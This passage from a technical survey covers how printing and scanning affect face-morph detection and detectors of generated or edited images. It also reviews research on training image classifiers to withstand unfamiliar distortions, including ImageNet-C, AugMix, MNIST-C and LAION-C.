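A border gate has an advantage over a passport office, because the traveller is standing in front of a camera. With a trustworthy picture of one person, software can try to subtract that person from the morph. In the earlier example, the cheek had a value of 168 in the morph and 180 in A's portrait. Solving the blending formula for B gives

```
B = ( M − (1 − α) × A ) / α = ( 168 − 0.7 × 180 ) / 0.3 = 140
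```

which is the original value. The division also magnifies errors. If printing darkens the morph by only 3 levels, the estimate for B falls by 10. In practice the software must also guess α and align two photographs from different days. Ferrara and colleagues nevertheless describe earlier work in which this method, called demorphing, was effective on both digital and scanned morphs. Other two-image detectors compare the internal descriptions that face-recognition networks produce. These depend on identity more than on noise, and Ngan and Grother find them more consistent across morphing methods than single-image detectors.

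Morph detectors are still not accurate enough to act on alone. According to Biometric Update, one of the leading two-image detectors catches about 72 percent of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of genuine photographs. If 10 of 100,000 travellers had morphs, it would catch about 7 of them and stop about 1,000 innocent people. Mei Ngan of NIST has suggested running such detectors in the background at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

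When a first-time applicant sends in a printed photograph, the passport office has no live face to compare it with. Ngan and Grother therefore recommend that offices take the photograph themselves or receive it directly from a certified photographer or a secure booth. The 2022 NIST presentation lists Norway and Sweden as countries that photograph applicants in person, with Germany due to follow in 2025. When the office takes the photograph, the applicant cannot replace it with a morph, and the image is not printed and scanned before it reaches the passport.

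## Detecting generated and edited images after printing

Besides morph detectors, some detectors separate photographs from generated images, and others identify edits such as blurring and warping. *CO-SPY* (2025), which presents a detector of generated images, divides such detectors into those that use meaningful features, such as the outline of a hand, and those that use texture. Much of the texture evidence is too faint for a person to see, and printing and scanning can remove it while leaving the outline of the hand intact.

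### What neighbouring pixels reveal

Suppose someone enlarges a picture to twice its width. The software has to invent every second pixel, and a simple method is to average the pixels on either side. A row with the values 100, 120 and 110 becomes 100, 110, 120, 115 and 110. A detector can predict each pixel from its neighbours and measure the error:

```
e = (left + right) / 2 − centre
```

The error is 0 at the interpolated pixels, 110 and 115. At the original pixel, 120, it is (110 + 115) / 2 − 120 = −7.5. Zeros and larger errors therefore alternate across the whole picture, though a viewer wouldn't notice the pattern.

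Image generators leave related traces. Many build a picture by enlarging a small grid of numbers in several steps. *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that this can produce a faint checkerboard or unusual frequencies.

Some networks use their first layer to predict each pixel from its neighbours. Each filter covers 5 × 5 pixels, with a weight of −1 at the centre and 24 other weights that add up to 1. A flat patch gives 0 at any brightness, so the filters remove most of the picture's content and pass mainly prediction errors to the later layers. Other detectors use a co-occurrence matrix, a table with 256 rows and 256 columns that counts how often each pair of pixel values occurs side by side. A variant also counts pairs of values from different colour channels.

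### How print-scan removes them

Nearly every step of printing and scanning disturbs these relationships. Halftoning replaces them with the printer's dot pattern. Printing in four inks changes the relationship between red, green and blue. Blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike in both genuine and altered pictures. The scanner samples the page on a grid that does not match the original pixels, so a pattern that repeated every second pixel changes its spacing or disappears.

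Noise alone would do much of the damage. The measurements by Tkachenko and colleagues imply a print-scan noise of about 10.4 grey levels. If the noise is independent at each pixel, it adds √1.5 × 10.4 ≈ 12.7 levels to the prediction error, because the error combines one whole pixel and two halves. Suppose the typical error was 0 at invented pixels and 5 at original ones. After printing and scanning, the two figures are

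```
invented:  √( 0² + 12.7² ) = 12.7
original:  √( 5² + 12.7² ) ≈ 13.7
```

A perfect regularity has shrunk to a difference of about 8 percent, even before blur and the change of grid. A difference that small may still be measurable over a large area, so it matters whether printing removes the evidence or only makes it harder to detect.

### Five detectors that fell to guessing

Ferreira, Nowroozi and Barni (2021) measured the loss in *VIPPRINT*. They printed 20,000 genuine and 20,000 generated faces on one Kyocera office laser printer and scanned them at 600 dots per inch. The generated faces came from three programs of that period, and the detection test used those from StyleGAN2, the most convincing of the three.

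The researchers trained five networks on 24,000 digital images, without augmentation, and tested them on 2,000 others. Three were general image networks (DenseNet, Inception-v3 and Xception) that classified patches of each image and took a majority vote. The other two, CoNet and CrossCoNet, used co-occurrence matrices. On digital images, the three general networks had an accuracy of 1.00, CrossCoNet 0.99 and CoNet 0.96. On the scans, all five had an accuracy of 0.50.

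Four of the five detectors labelled every scan as genuine. The fifth, CrossCoNet, flagged 212 of the 1,000 generated faces, which Ferreira and colleagues call a minor exception. But it also flagged 204 of the 1,000 genuine faces, so it barely distinguished generated faces from genuine ones.

These results show that the detectors failed, but they are weaker evidence that the scans contained nothing detectable. Accuracy depends on a fixed threshold, and printing may have shifted all the scores to one side of it. The majority vote can also hide a difference between generated and genuine faces. If a network flagged 30 percent of the patches in each generated face and 10 percent in each genuine one, it would still label every face as genuine.

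The scans also seem to have been larger than the training images. Each digital test image yielded about nine patches of 299 × 299 pixels, whereas the StyleGAN2 part of the printed collection yielded about 35 per image, which suggests each face was about twice as wide in pixels. As with the exam letters, the change of size could account for some of the loss, since a pattern that repeated every two pixels would then repeat every four. Shrinking the scans to the original size before classification would have been an easy way to check this.

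### Evidence that survives

An earlier and much smaller test found only a partial loss. In *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a network to recognise faces subtly reshaped with Photoshop, for instance by widening the nose. They made the training examples by scripting Photoshop to apply random changes to real photographs. People shown an original and an altered version side by side picked the altered one only 53.5 percent of the time.

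Wang and colleagues printed and scanned 60 of the images on a Canon office copier. The network's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 69.2 percent, which is still better than chance. The standard error was 6.0 points, so the true figure is plausibly between about 57 and 81 percent. The network had never trained on scans, but its training had included JPEG compression, different resizing methods, and changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. Without this augmentation, it did slightly worse on the scans. Heavy blur reduced its accuracy to chance, so it evidently used fine detail, some of which survives printing and scanning.

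Reflections in the eyes are another clue that survives printing. Both eyes usually face the same lights, so their highlights should match, but in older generated faces they often didn't. *SPRITZ-PS* (Nowroozi and Conti, 2024) compared the left and right irises in printed and scanned faces. The similarity was 85 to 95 percent for genuine faces and at most 76 percent for StyleGAN faces. The highlights probably survive because they cover many pixels. Newer generators may draw matching highlights, which would make this clue useless even on a digital file.

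### Retraining on three printers

Training a detector on scans directly tests whether they still contain usable evidence. In *Printing and scanning investigation for image counter forensics*, Joren, Gupta and Raviv (2022) did this for edits to whole photographs. An earlier version of the study, *Printing and Scanning Attack for Image Counter Forensics* by James, Gupta and Raviv (2020), has the same results.

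The networks had to identify which of five edits, if any, a picture had undergone. The edits were faint added noise, blur, JPEG compression, enlargement, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The researchers printed 50 pictures of each of the six kinds on each of three office machines, a Dell and two Xeroxes. They scanned all 900 pages on the Dell and cut the scans into blocks. One of the three networks had the prediction-error filters in its first layer, another was Xception, and the third was a new design that combined features of both.

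After training on digital files, all three networks were over 99 percent accurate on digital blocks. On scans they scored between 16 and 20 percent, where guessing would score about 17. Compression and enlargement resemble what printing and scanning do to any picture, so the researchers also tried the task without those two classes. With the remaining four, the networks scored between 22 and 26 percent on scans, again no better than guessing. JPEG compression alone had lowered accuracy less, to between 43 and 51 percent.

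The table shows what training on scans recovered. It gives the accuracy of the new network on four classes, for which guessing scores 0.25.

| Training images | Digital | Dell | First Xerox | Second Xerox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital only | 0.997 | 0.235 | 0.237 | 0.239 |
| First Xerox only | 0.365 | 0.456 | 0.753 | 0.572 |
| All three printers | 0.245 | 0.713 | 0.696 | 0.663 |
| All three printers and digital | 0.963 | 0.661 | 0.674 | 0.696 |

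Training on scans from the first Xerox raised one network's accuracy on that machine from chance level to 75 percent. The other two networks reached 67 and 70 percent. The scans therefore contained evidence of the edits, which the networks trained on digital files had not learned to use.

Some of the improvement carried over to the other printers. The network scored 50 points above guessing on the first Xerox, 32 on the second and 21 on the Dell. Joren and colleagues call this transfer weak, which is fair for practical use, though it is well above zero. The same scanner read all the pages, so the differences come from the printers. Transfer might be weaker if the scanner were different too.

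They also conclude that combining the printers in training did not improve accuracy on any single one. Their results support this only for the first Xerox, where accuracy fell from 75.3 to 69.6 percent. They give no scores for training and testing on the Dell alone or the second Xerox alone. Combined training scored 26 points higher on the Dell and 9 points higher on the second Xerox than training on the first Xerox did. Even the fall on the first Xerox may be due to chance, because the validation set for one printer had only 420 blocks, and blocks from the same page are not independent.

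The last row is the most encouraging for a developer. Networks trained only on scans had 24.5 percent accuracy on digital files. Making a quarter of the training images digital raised this to 96.3 percent, while the average accuracy over the three printers fell by only about 1 point. The ballot researchers included unprinted bubbles in their denoiser's training data for a similar reason.

Networks can also identify which printer produced an image. The three networks in this study identified the right printer for between 90 and 96 percent of blocks. In a separate experiment with eight printers, Ferreira and colleagues' best network reached an F-measure of 0.91, and most of its mistakes were confusions between two Kyocera models. Each printer evidently adds a distinctive texture in the same fine detail that holds the traces of editing, which may be why a detector trained on one printer does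 worse on another.

### Too little data, or nothing left to find?

Even the best network still misclassified a quarter of the blocks from the printer it had trained on. More training data might fix this, unless printing has made some edited and unedited pictures impossible to tell apart. For a detector with two equally common classes, the limit is

```
best possible accuracy = 1/2 + D/2
```

Here D is the largest difference that any rule could achieve between the share of altered pictures it flags and the share of genuine pictures it flags. If D is 0, scans of altered and genuine pictures are statistically identical, so no training can help. Printing can lower D but can't raise it, because it adds no information about the picture's origin.

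A detector's score gives only a lower bound on D, so a detector's failure can't prove that D is zero. CrossCoNet's gap on the Kyocera scans was 0.212 − 0.204 = 0.008, but another detector might have had a larger gap. The 69.2 percent accuracy on Photoshopped faces implies a gap of about 0.38, if the test had equal numbers of altered and unaltered faces.

Joren and colleagues trained on only 1,722 blocks from the first Xerox, compared with about 149,000 in the digital training set. (One passage gives the 2,142 blocks from each printer as the total for each kind of edit, which would make the shortage less severe.) They suggest that even the combined set may have been too small, but think the printers probably differ too much for one network to fit them all. The combined set can't show which explanation is right, because its threefold increase in blocks came from adding printers rather than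 more pages from the same printer.

The faint noise is the edit most likely to vanish. It had a standard deviation of only 2 grey levels, much less than print-scan noise. Each original pixel covered about 2 × 2 pixels of the scan, and averaging those four would reduce print-scan noise from 10.4 to 5.2 levels. The remaining variation would be

```
unedited:     5.2
noise added:  √( 5.2² + 2² ) ≈ 5.6
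```

This is a difference of about 7 percent. A block of 299 × 299 scanned pixels covers about 22,000 original pixels. If every pixel is independent, that is enough to measure the variation to within half a percent, so even the faint noise remains detectable. On real pages, however, the picture's own texture, the dot pattern and differences between sheets probably change the variation by much more than 7 percent. A network would need many examples to learn to discount these effects, and more of them when the surviving evidence is weaker, so the two explanations overlap.

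The score of 75.3 percent is also consistent with losing only some of the evidence. A network that always recognised blur and median filtering, but had to guess between unedited pictures and those with faint noise, would score 75 percent. This explanation is a guess, because other patterns of error could produce the same figure, and Joren and colleagues show which classes were confused only for networks trained on digital files.

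Too little data seems the better explanation for many of the remaining errors, because 1,722 blocks from about 40 pages per class are very few for a deep network. Researchers could test this with a learning curve, training on a quarter, half and all of the pages from one printer, then adding new pages from the same machine. If accuracy levelled off well below 100 percent, that would point to lost evidence, at least for that kind of network.

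### Imitation scans as training for other kinds of damage

Training on scans may also help detectors with images that were never printed. Purnekar, Abady and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Synthetic Images Detection*, simulated printing and scanning to make detectors of generated images robust to processing in general. They considered it impossible to collect enough real scans, so they augmented their training data with imitation scans from a CycleGAN, which can be trained without matched pairs of originals and scans.

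Developers usually augment training images with a chosen list of operations, such as compression, rotation, colour changes, noise and filtering, which makes the detector robust to those operations but not to others. Printing and scanning damages a picture in many ways at once. Purnekar and colleagues reason that a detector trained to give the right answer after such damage has to rely on sturdier features, which should also survive other processing. They report that detectors trained this way, on several kinds of image, were more robust even to operations absent from training.

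That result supports the argument, but a detector trained on imitation scans can still rely on fragile features. Scans look different from clean files, so a network can learn a separate set of features for each. The network that Joren and colleagues trained on both may have done this, since it scored 96 percent on digital files and only about 68 percent on scans. Such a detector would stay accurate on untouched images, but its response to a blurred or compressed file would depend on which set of features it applied. Purnekar and colleagues' detectors improved on unfamiliar processing, which suggests that they did not separate the two cases completely.

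As in morph detection, the CycleGAN may preserve traces that a real printer would erase. Even if results improve on compressed or filtered files, only a test on real prints can reveal this problem, preferably with printers whose scans were not used to train the CycleGAN. Comparing the CycleGAN with plain blur and noise of similar strength would also help, because any severe damage might lead a detector to rely on features that survive damage.

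### Detectors on recaptured images

Later measurements fit reasonably well with the assumption that features which survive printing also survive milder processing. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues tested 17 detectors on 10,000 genuine and 10,000 generated images. They sent copies of the images through messaging and social media services two to six times. They also recaptured the images by scanning a colour print, photographing a print, photographing a screen or photographing a projection, each with equal probability. The table gives percentages for six of the detectors.

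| Detector | Generated caught, digital | Generated caught, shared online | Generated caught, recaptured | Genuine flagged, recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 | 3.8 |
| GramNet | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 38.0 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 16.9 |
| DNF | 90.6 | 91.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Online sharing had little effect on the first three detectors, and they still caught most of the generated images after recapture. DNF and DIRE were also almost unaffected by online sharing, but they missed nearly all the generated images after recapture. A developer who tested them only on compressed files would have thought them robust. The recapture figures combine all four recapture methods, so they don't show how much of the loss comes from scanned prints.

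AIDE lost the least accuracy, and Li and colleagues think this is because it uses features of the picture's content, taken from a large pretrained model called CLIP. CLIP features can't be the whole explanation, because UnivFD, another detector in the test, also relies on them, and the share of generated images it detected fell from 64.8 to 36.2 percent. AIDE also uses noise patterns, and the combination may matter more than either part.

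People also did worse on recaptured images. In the same study, 192 participants judged original, shared and recaptured pictures, looked at a few labelled examples and then took the test again. Their accuracy on recaptured images rose from 62.7 to 71.5 percent for everyday scenes and from 47.2 to 62.6 percent for subjects such as wars and disasters. Some of this improvement may come from practice rather than the examples, but accuracy well above guessing still means that some visible evidence survived recapture.

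### The cost on untouched images, and the choice of augmentations

Augmentation can make a detector worse on clean files, because it reduces the detector's use of faint but reliable traces. In the Photoshop study by Wang and colleagues, ordinary augmentation lowered accuracy from 97.0 to 93.7 percent on clean files with random edits, and from 89.0 to 83.0 percent on a set of 100 images, half of them altered by a professional artist. Augmentation helped when the researchers uploaded the artist's set to Facebook, which compresses pictures. The network trained with it scored 67.0 percent, and the one trained without it scored 57.0.

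Augmentation thus lowered accuracy by 6 points on untouched pictures and raised it by 10 on Facebook's copies. It would raise overall accuracy if more than about 38 percent of the pictures had been through Facebook, though this figure is very rough because the test used only 100 images. A third network, trained with augmentation on larger images, scored 90.0 percent on the untouched set but only 55.0 percent on the Facebook copies, presumably because it relied on finer traces that the compression removed.

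Augmentation initially had a different purpose in detectors of generated images. *CNN Generated Images Are Surprisingly Easy to Spot... for Now* (2020) used it to help a detector trained on a single generator recognise the output of others. *Composite Data Augmentations for Synthetic Image Detection against Real-World Perturbations* (2025) built on that work and searched for the best set of augmentations. Amarantidou, Koutlis and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with each candidate, kept the best, tried adding each of the others, and repeated the process.

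Training with JPEG compression, blur and colour inversion together gave the best result, raising average precision, a measure of ranking, by 22.5 percent relative to training without them. Adding a fourth augmentation did not help and sometimes made results worse. AutoAugment, a ready-made mixture of image changes, gave an average precision of 96.2 percent on clean images but lowered it on damaged ones.

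The test images were damaged with compression, blur and noise, two of which were in the winning set, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the models handle unfamiliar damage. When Amarantidou and colleagues shrank the test images to 224 × 224 pixels, average precision fell by between 28 and 42 percent for all their models, mainly because of the high-resolution images. Printing and scanning almost always change a picture's size in pixels, which may also lower precision on scans. Amarantidou and colleagues cite Purnekar and colleagues but did not include print-scan among their candidate augmentations. It would be a natural addition, but they found that a few augmentations work better than many, so it would be worth also testing it as a replacement for blur or noise.

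Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, used no augmentation. They left large pretrained image models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on the features. With DINOv3 as the pretrained model, this method reached an average accuracy of 94.0 percent on four collections of pictures from the internet, compared with 85.0 percent for the best specialised detector. The older DINOv2 reached only 63.6 percent with the same training, so the features mattered far more than the classifier. Zhou and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on many generated pictures. The method did poorly on edits to a small part of a picture. Its accuracy also dropped noticeably when someone had photographed the picture from a screen, so better features have not removed the need for training or testing on recaptured images.

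*Beyond Natural Images* (2026) reports that detectors do much worse on generated documents than on generated photographs, and that areas dense with text hold the strongest evidence. It leaves reproduced documents to future work. Ink spread and low scanning resolution change more pixels in small text than elsewhere, so a detector that depends on small text could lose much of its accuracy on a scanned page.

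## Training on one distortion and testing on another

A classifier can train on many simulated prints and still fail on real ones. For example, a hypothetical ballot reader measures only the darkness of a bubble, from 0 (white) to 1 (black), and counts a vote if the darkness exceeds a fixed threshold. The developer simulates printing by adding a random amount of up to 0.15 to the darkness of each training image, but the real printer adds 0.35.

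| Invented example | Blank bubble | Filled bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Simulated print | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Real print | 0.50 | 1.00 (the maximum) |

A darkness threshold of 0.45 separates blank bubbles from filled ones in all the training images. On real prints, every blank bubble is darker than 0.45, so the reader counts every blank as a vote. More simulated images would not help, because none would contain a blank darker than 0.30.

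Any threshold between 0.30 and 0.70 would have scored perfectly in training. A threshold of 0.60 would also have worked on the real printer, but choosing it over 0.45 would have been luck, since both fit the training images equally well. If the simulation had added up to 0.40, blanks would have reached 0.55, ruling out 0.45. Adding up to 0.60 would have made some blanks darker than an unprinted filled bubble, and then no threshold would be right for every image.

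A better reader would subtract the darkness of the paper beside the bubble from the darkness of the bubble itself, which cancels any darkening that affects both equally. Training with mild darkening does little to teach a network this, because a fixed threshold already works on those images.

### Networks trained on one kind of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, found a similar failure in real networks. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of distortion, to sort photographs into 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. The networks consistently outperformed people on the distortion they were trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than chance (6.25 percent) on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every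 pixel. A network trained on uniform noise also failed on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to people.

Adding more distortions to the training did not solve the problem. Two more networks were each trained on every distortion except one of the two types of noise. They did well on the eight distortions used in their training, but scored 11 to 14 percent on the noise that was left out. A network trained on that noise scored over 70 percent.

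One possible reason is that the two kinds of noise need different corrections. For example, if nine pixels have a true value of 100 and salt-and-pepper noise turns two of them white, their median is still 100, but their mean rises to 134. If uniform noise instead adds between −90 and 90 to each pixel, the mean is typically off by 17 grey levels and the median by 27. If a network learns something like a median from salt-and-pepper noise, that training does not also teach it to average.

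Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, objected that the noise in the earlier study was far too strong. They took a network already trained on clean images and trained it further with Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve. They tuned the strength of the noise and added it to only half of the images in each training batch. This method beat almost all earlier ones for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a test set with 15 distortions. Only three of the 15 are kinds of noise, but the training also helped with the others.

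The two results are compatible. Very strong noise hides most of an image's detail, so a network may have to learn special features for it. Mild noise leaves the usual features usable and mainly reduces the network's reliance on the most fragile ones. Rusak and colleagues also started with a trained network, which may have preserved features that training from scratch on heavy noise would not produce.

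### Better on noise, worse on blur

Training on one distortion can also make a classifier worse on another. *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) measured this with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten categories. The table gives the paper's accuracy results in percent, averaged over five strengths of each distortion.

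| Training | Clean | Gaussian noise | Salt-and-pepper noise | Gaussian blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 88.4 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 61.4 | 56.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.5 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 23.5 | 20.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 68.8 | 29.3 | 30.3 | 73.4 | 50.5 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 83.4 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 69.4 | 53.0 |
| All five test distortions | 80.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
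| Random removal of detail | 87.0 | 57.1 | 61.2 | 77.2 | 70.9 |

Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise by 16.5 points, so training on one type of noise can protect against another. But it lowered accuracy on Gaussian blur by 38 points and on clean images by 23. This is likely because the heavily noisy training images are all rough, while a blurred image is even smoother than a clean one. Training on Gaussian blur lowered accuracy even on motion blur, by 6 points.

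The noise was much stronger than a scanner's. Its variance ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, so if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the weakest noise had a standard deviation of about 81 grey levels out of 255. The measurements by Tkachenko and colleagues imply a standard deviation of about 10 grey levels for print-scan. The size of the losses is therefore a poor guide to the effect of realistic scan noise.

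The last row shows results for the method that the 2018 paper proposes. The method splits each training image into coarse and fine patterns, removes those weaker than a random cut-off, and rebuilds the image. The removed patterns are mostly fine detail, so this process is similar to blurring, and the good results on blurred images are unsurprising. The improvement on noisy images is better evidence of transfer to other distortions, since training included no noise. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.5 points.

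A smaller experiment also suggests that the range of the training distortions matters. In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) simulated faulty camera pixels. Training on images whose faulty pixels were always black lowered accuracy on images whose faulty pixels were always at full brightness by up to 4 percent. Training with faulty pixels of random colours, which can fall near either extreme, gave over 86 percent accuracy on all three kinds of fault.

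### Keeping the test distortions out of training

If developers train on the distortions in a test, the score no longer measures how a classifier handles unfamiliar damage. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who introduced the ImageNet-C test set in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, discourage training on its distortions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. The test set applies 15 software-generated distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation pictures. The four groups of distortions are noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as low contrast and JPEG compression. Several resemble part of what printing and scanning do, but none imitates halftoning, ink spread or skew.

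Hendrycks and Dietterich summarise the results by mean corruption error (mCE), which divides a network's error on distorted images by AlexNet's, and list the error on clean images beside it. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9 percent, compared with 43.5 percent for AlexNet, and an mCE of 76.7, where AlexNet's is 100. It made 45 percent fewer mistakes on clean images but only about 23 percent fewer on distorted ones. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they also calculated a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error before the division. By that measure, robustness declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet.

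Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, built a similar test from handwritten digits. They started with 31 distortions, trained a small convolutional network on 30 at a time, and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy on the left-out distortion rose only from 90.4 to 91.7 percent, but it reached 98.0 percent when training included all 31.

The average gain is small because large losses on some distortions offset large gains on others. These are some of the results for the 15 distortions in the final test set.

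| Distortion left out of training | Clean training | Training on the other 30 | Training on this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 56.3% | 87.4% | 99.1% |
| Outlines only | 67.2% | 74.0% | 99.1% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 96.6% | 99.3% |
| Brightness | 97.3% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| Change of size | 96.0% | 85.4% | 99.4% |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5% | 75.4% | 99.3% |

Accuracy improved on nine of the 15 distortions and fell on six. The average gain came from shifted digits, and average accuracy on the other 14 distortions fell by about 0.6 points. A developer who added thirty distortions without testing their effect might therefore have made the classifier worse on digits of an unfamiliar size. Unfamiliar size was the main problem with the exam letters in Offenburg.

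### How far apart two distortions are

A training set that leaves out a distortion can still contain images that resemble it. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on overlaid copies of an image that had been shifted or otherwise moved. No training image had motion blur, but the networks did much better on motion-blurred images than a network with ordinary training. Overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur. Overlaying copies with altered colours did not help.

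To measure such similarities, Mintun and colleagues used the last hidden layer of a trained network, which describes an image as a list of numbers. Write F(x) for that list. The position of a transformation t is the average change it makes:

```
f(t) = average over images x of [ F(t(x)) − F(x) ]
```

The distance from a training method to a test distortion is then the distance to its nearest sample:

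```
distance = smallest | f(a) − average f(c) |
           over many sampled augmentations a
```

Here c stands for random versions of the test distortion. The vertical bars mean ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose the list has only two numbers and a real print lies at (0, 4). A method that always blurs lies at (4, 0), 5.7 units away. If one training image in a hundred instead has a transformation at (0, 3), the method's average position hardly moves, but its nearest sample is now 1 unit from the print.

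Mintun and colleagues chose the nearest sample because networks can learn from rare examples. They trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the image. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. A developer can therefore include unusual printer settings in a simulator without making them common, as long as the usual settings remain.

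They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with each of the 512 subsets of nine simple transformations. For 12 of 15 test distortions, smaller distances went with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the distances and errors were in exactly the same order. Brightness was one of the exceptions, which matters for printing because dot gain mainly changes brightness. So the measure might not have predicted the failure of the invented ballot reader.

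Mintun and colleagues next built 30 new distortions, including warps, colour changes and sparkles, and selected the ten farthest from ImageNet-C as a test set. They adjusted the strengths so that the new set was about as hard as the old one for a network with ordinary training, and fixed the selection method before seeing how other training methods performed. The table gives ResNet-50's error in percent and the gain in percentage points over ordinary training.

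| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new distortions | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, new distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Painting styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Noise in a square patch | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
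| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Every method lost part of its gain when the distortions changed. Noise in a square patch and AugMix performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new distortions AugMix kept more than half of its gain and the patch method kept an eighth. Learned noise, a later method by Rusak and colleagues, uses a second network to search for the noise that causes the most mistakes. It also lost more than half of its gain.

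The new set of distortions was evidently not harder in general. Five robust networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on it, and three of them did better. However, the set has only ten distortions, so the averages depend on which ones are included. Without two of them, AutoAugment and the noise patches were almost no better than ordinary training, while AugMix was still 3 points better.

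### Training on many varied distortions

AugMix comes from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*. Its program makes three altered copies of each training picture, applying between one and three random operations to each, such as rotation, shifting or reducing the number of colours. It then blends the copies with one another and with the original:

```
x_new = m × x + (1 − m) × ( w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + w₃ × x₃ )
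```

The weights are random, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. Blending keeps the picture recognisable even when one copy is badly distorted. Training also penalises the network if its predictions for the original and two such blends differ.

On CIFAR-10's version of the 15 distortions, this reduced the error of a Wide ResNet from 26.9 to 11.2 percent. Random operations alone reduced it to 17.0 percent, adding blending reduced it to 13.1, and adding the penalty reduced it to 11.2, so variety provided most of the gain. On ImageNet-C, the mCE fell from 80.6 to 68.4, and the clean error fell from 23.9 to 22.4 percent. Part of the improvement in mCE could be due to details of training or testing, which can change the score by several points. Hendrycks and Dietterich had measured an mCE of 76.7 for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error as the baseline here.

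Hendrycks and colleagues removed operations that overlapped with the test, including changes of contrast and brightness, and used no blur or noise. But blending can imitate blur. If the original has a one-pixel black line, m is 0.5, and the three copies shift the line to different places with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the result has a half-strength line and three fainter ones at 25, 15 and 10 percent. AugMix's second-largest improvement among the 15 distortions was on motion blur. Mintun and colleagues found in their tests that such similarity explains some but not all of AugMix's success.

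Augmentation is still a dominant approach to such damage, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). Recent methods add more elaborate kinds of variety. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) combined generated images with style transfer, which redraws a picture with the textures and colours of a painting. They used a million small generated pictures and the styles of 1,000 paintings. They reasoned that generated objects have good shapes but slightly unrealistic textures, which style transfer replaces.

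Their best network reached 93.54 percent accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C's distortions, compared with 92.8 percent for NoisyMix, the previous leader, when trained for equally long. Their network scored 88.4 percent on the dissimilar distortions from Mintun and colleagues and 97.01 percent on clean images.

In shorter training runs on CIFAR-10, ordinary training scored 71.6 percent on the familiar distortions and 70.5 percent on the dissimilar ones. A mixture of simple random operations, erased patches and noise raised these scores to 91.7 and 86.1 percent. Adding the generated images and painting styles raised them to 92.4 and 86.5 percent. The simple mixture therefore accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the gain on the dissimilar distortions was about three quarters as large as on the familiar ones.

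The new components helped more on TinyImageNet, a harder set of small images. Siedel and colleagues reached 49.3 percent on the familiar distortions, against 40.9 percent for the best older method. These figures are the best of three shorter runs, so they are slightly optimistic, and style transfer more than doubled the training time.

These results counter the pessimism of 2018 by showing that training on varied distortions can protect against others that look quite different, without reducing accuracy on clean pictures. The protection is still incomplete. Even the best CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 3% of clean pictures and between 11% and 12% of pictures with distortions unlike those used in training.

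### Distortions that are rare on the web

Many current models are trained on very large collections of web images, so it is hard to find a distortion that is absent from their training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, and easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital effects. High scores on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar distortions.

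They designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, each with five strengths. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, one breaks it into bent vertical lines, and one changes the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The task is to choose among 16 broad categories. The features of the new images were about 70 units from those of the web collection, compared with 40 for ImageNet-C.

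Li and colleagues then fine-tuned a large web-trained transformer on the exact distortions to check that they had not erased the objects.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
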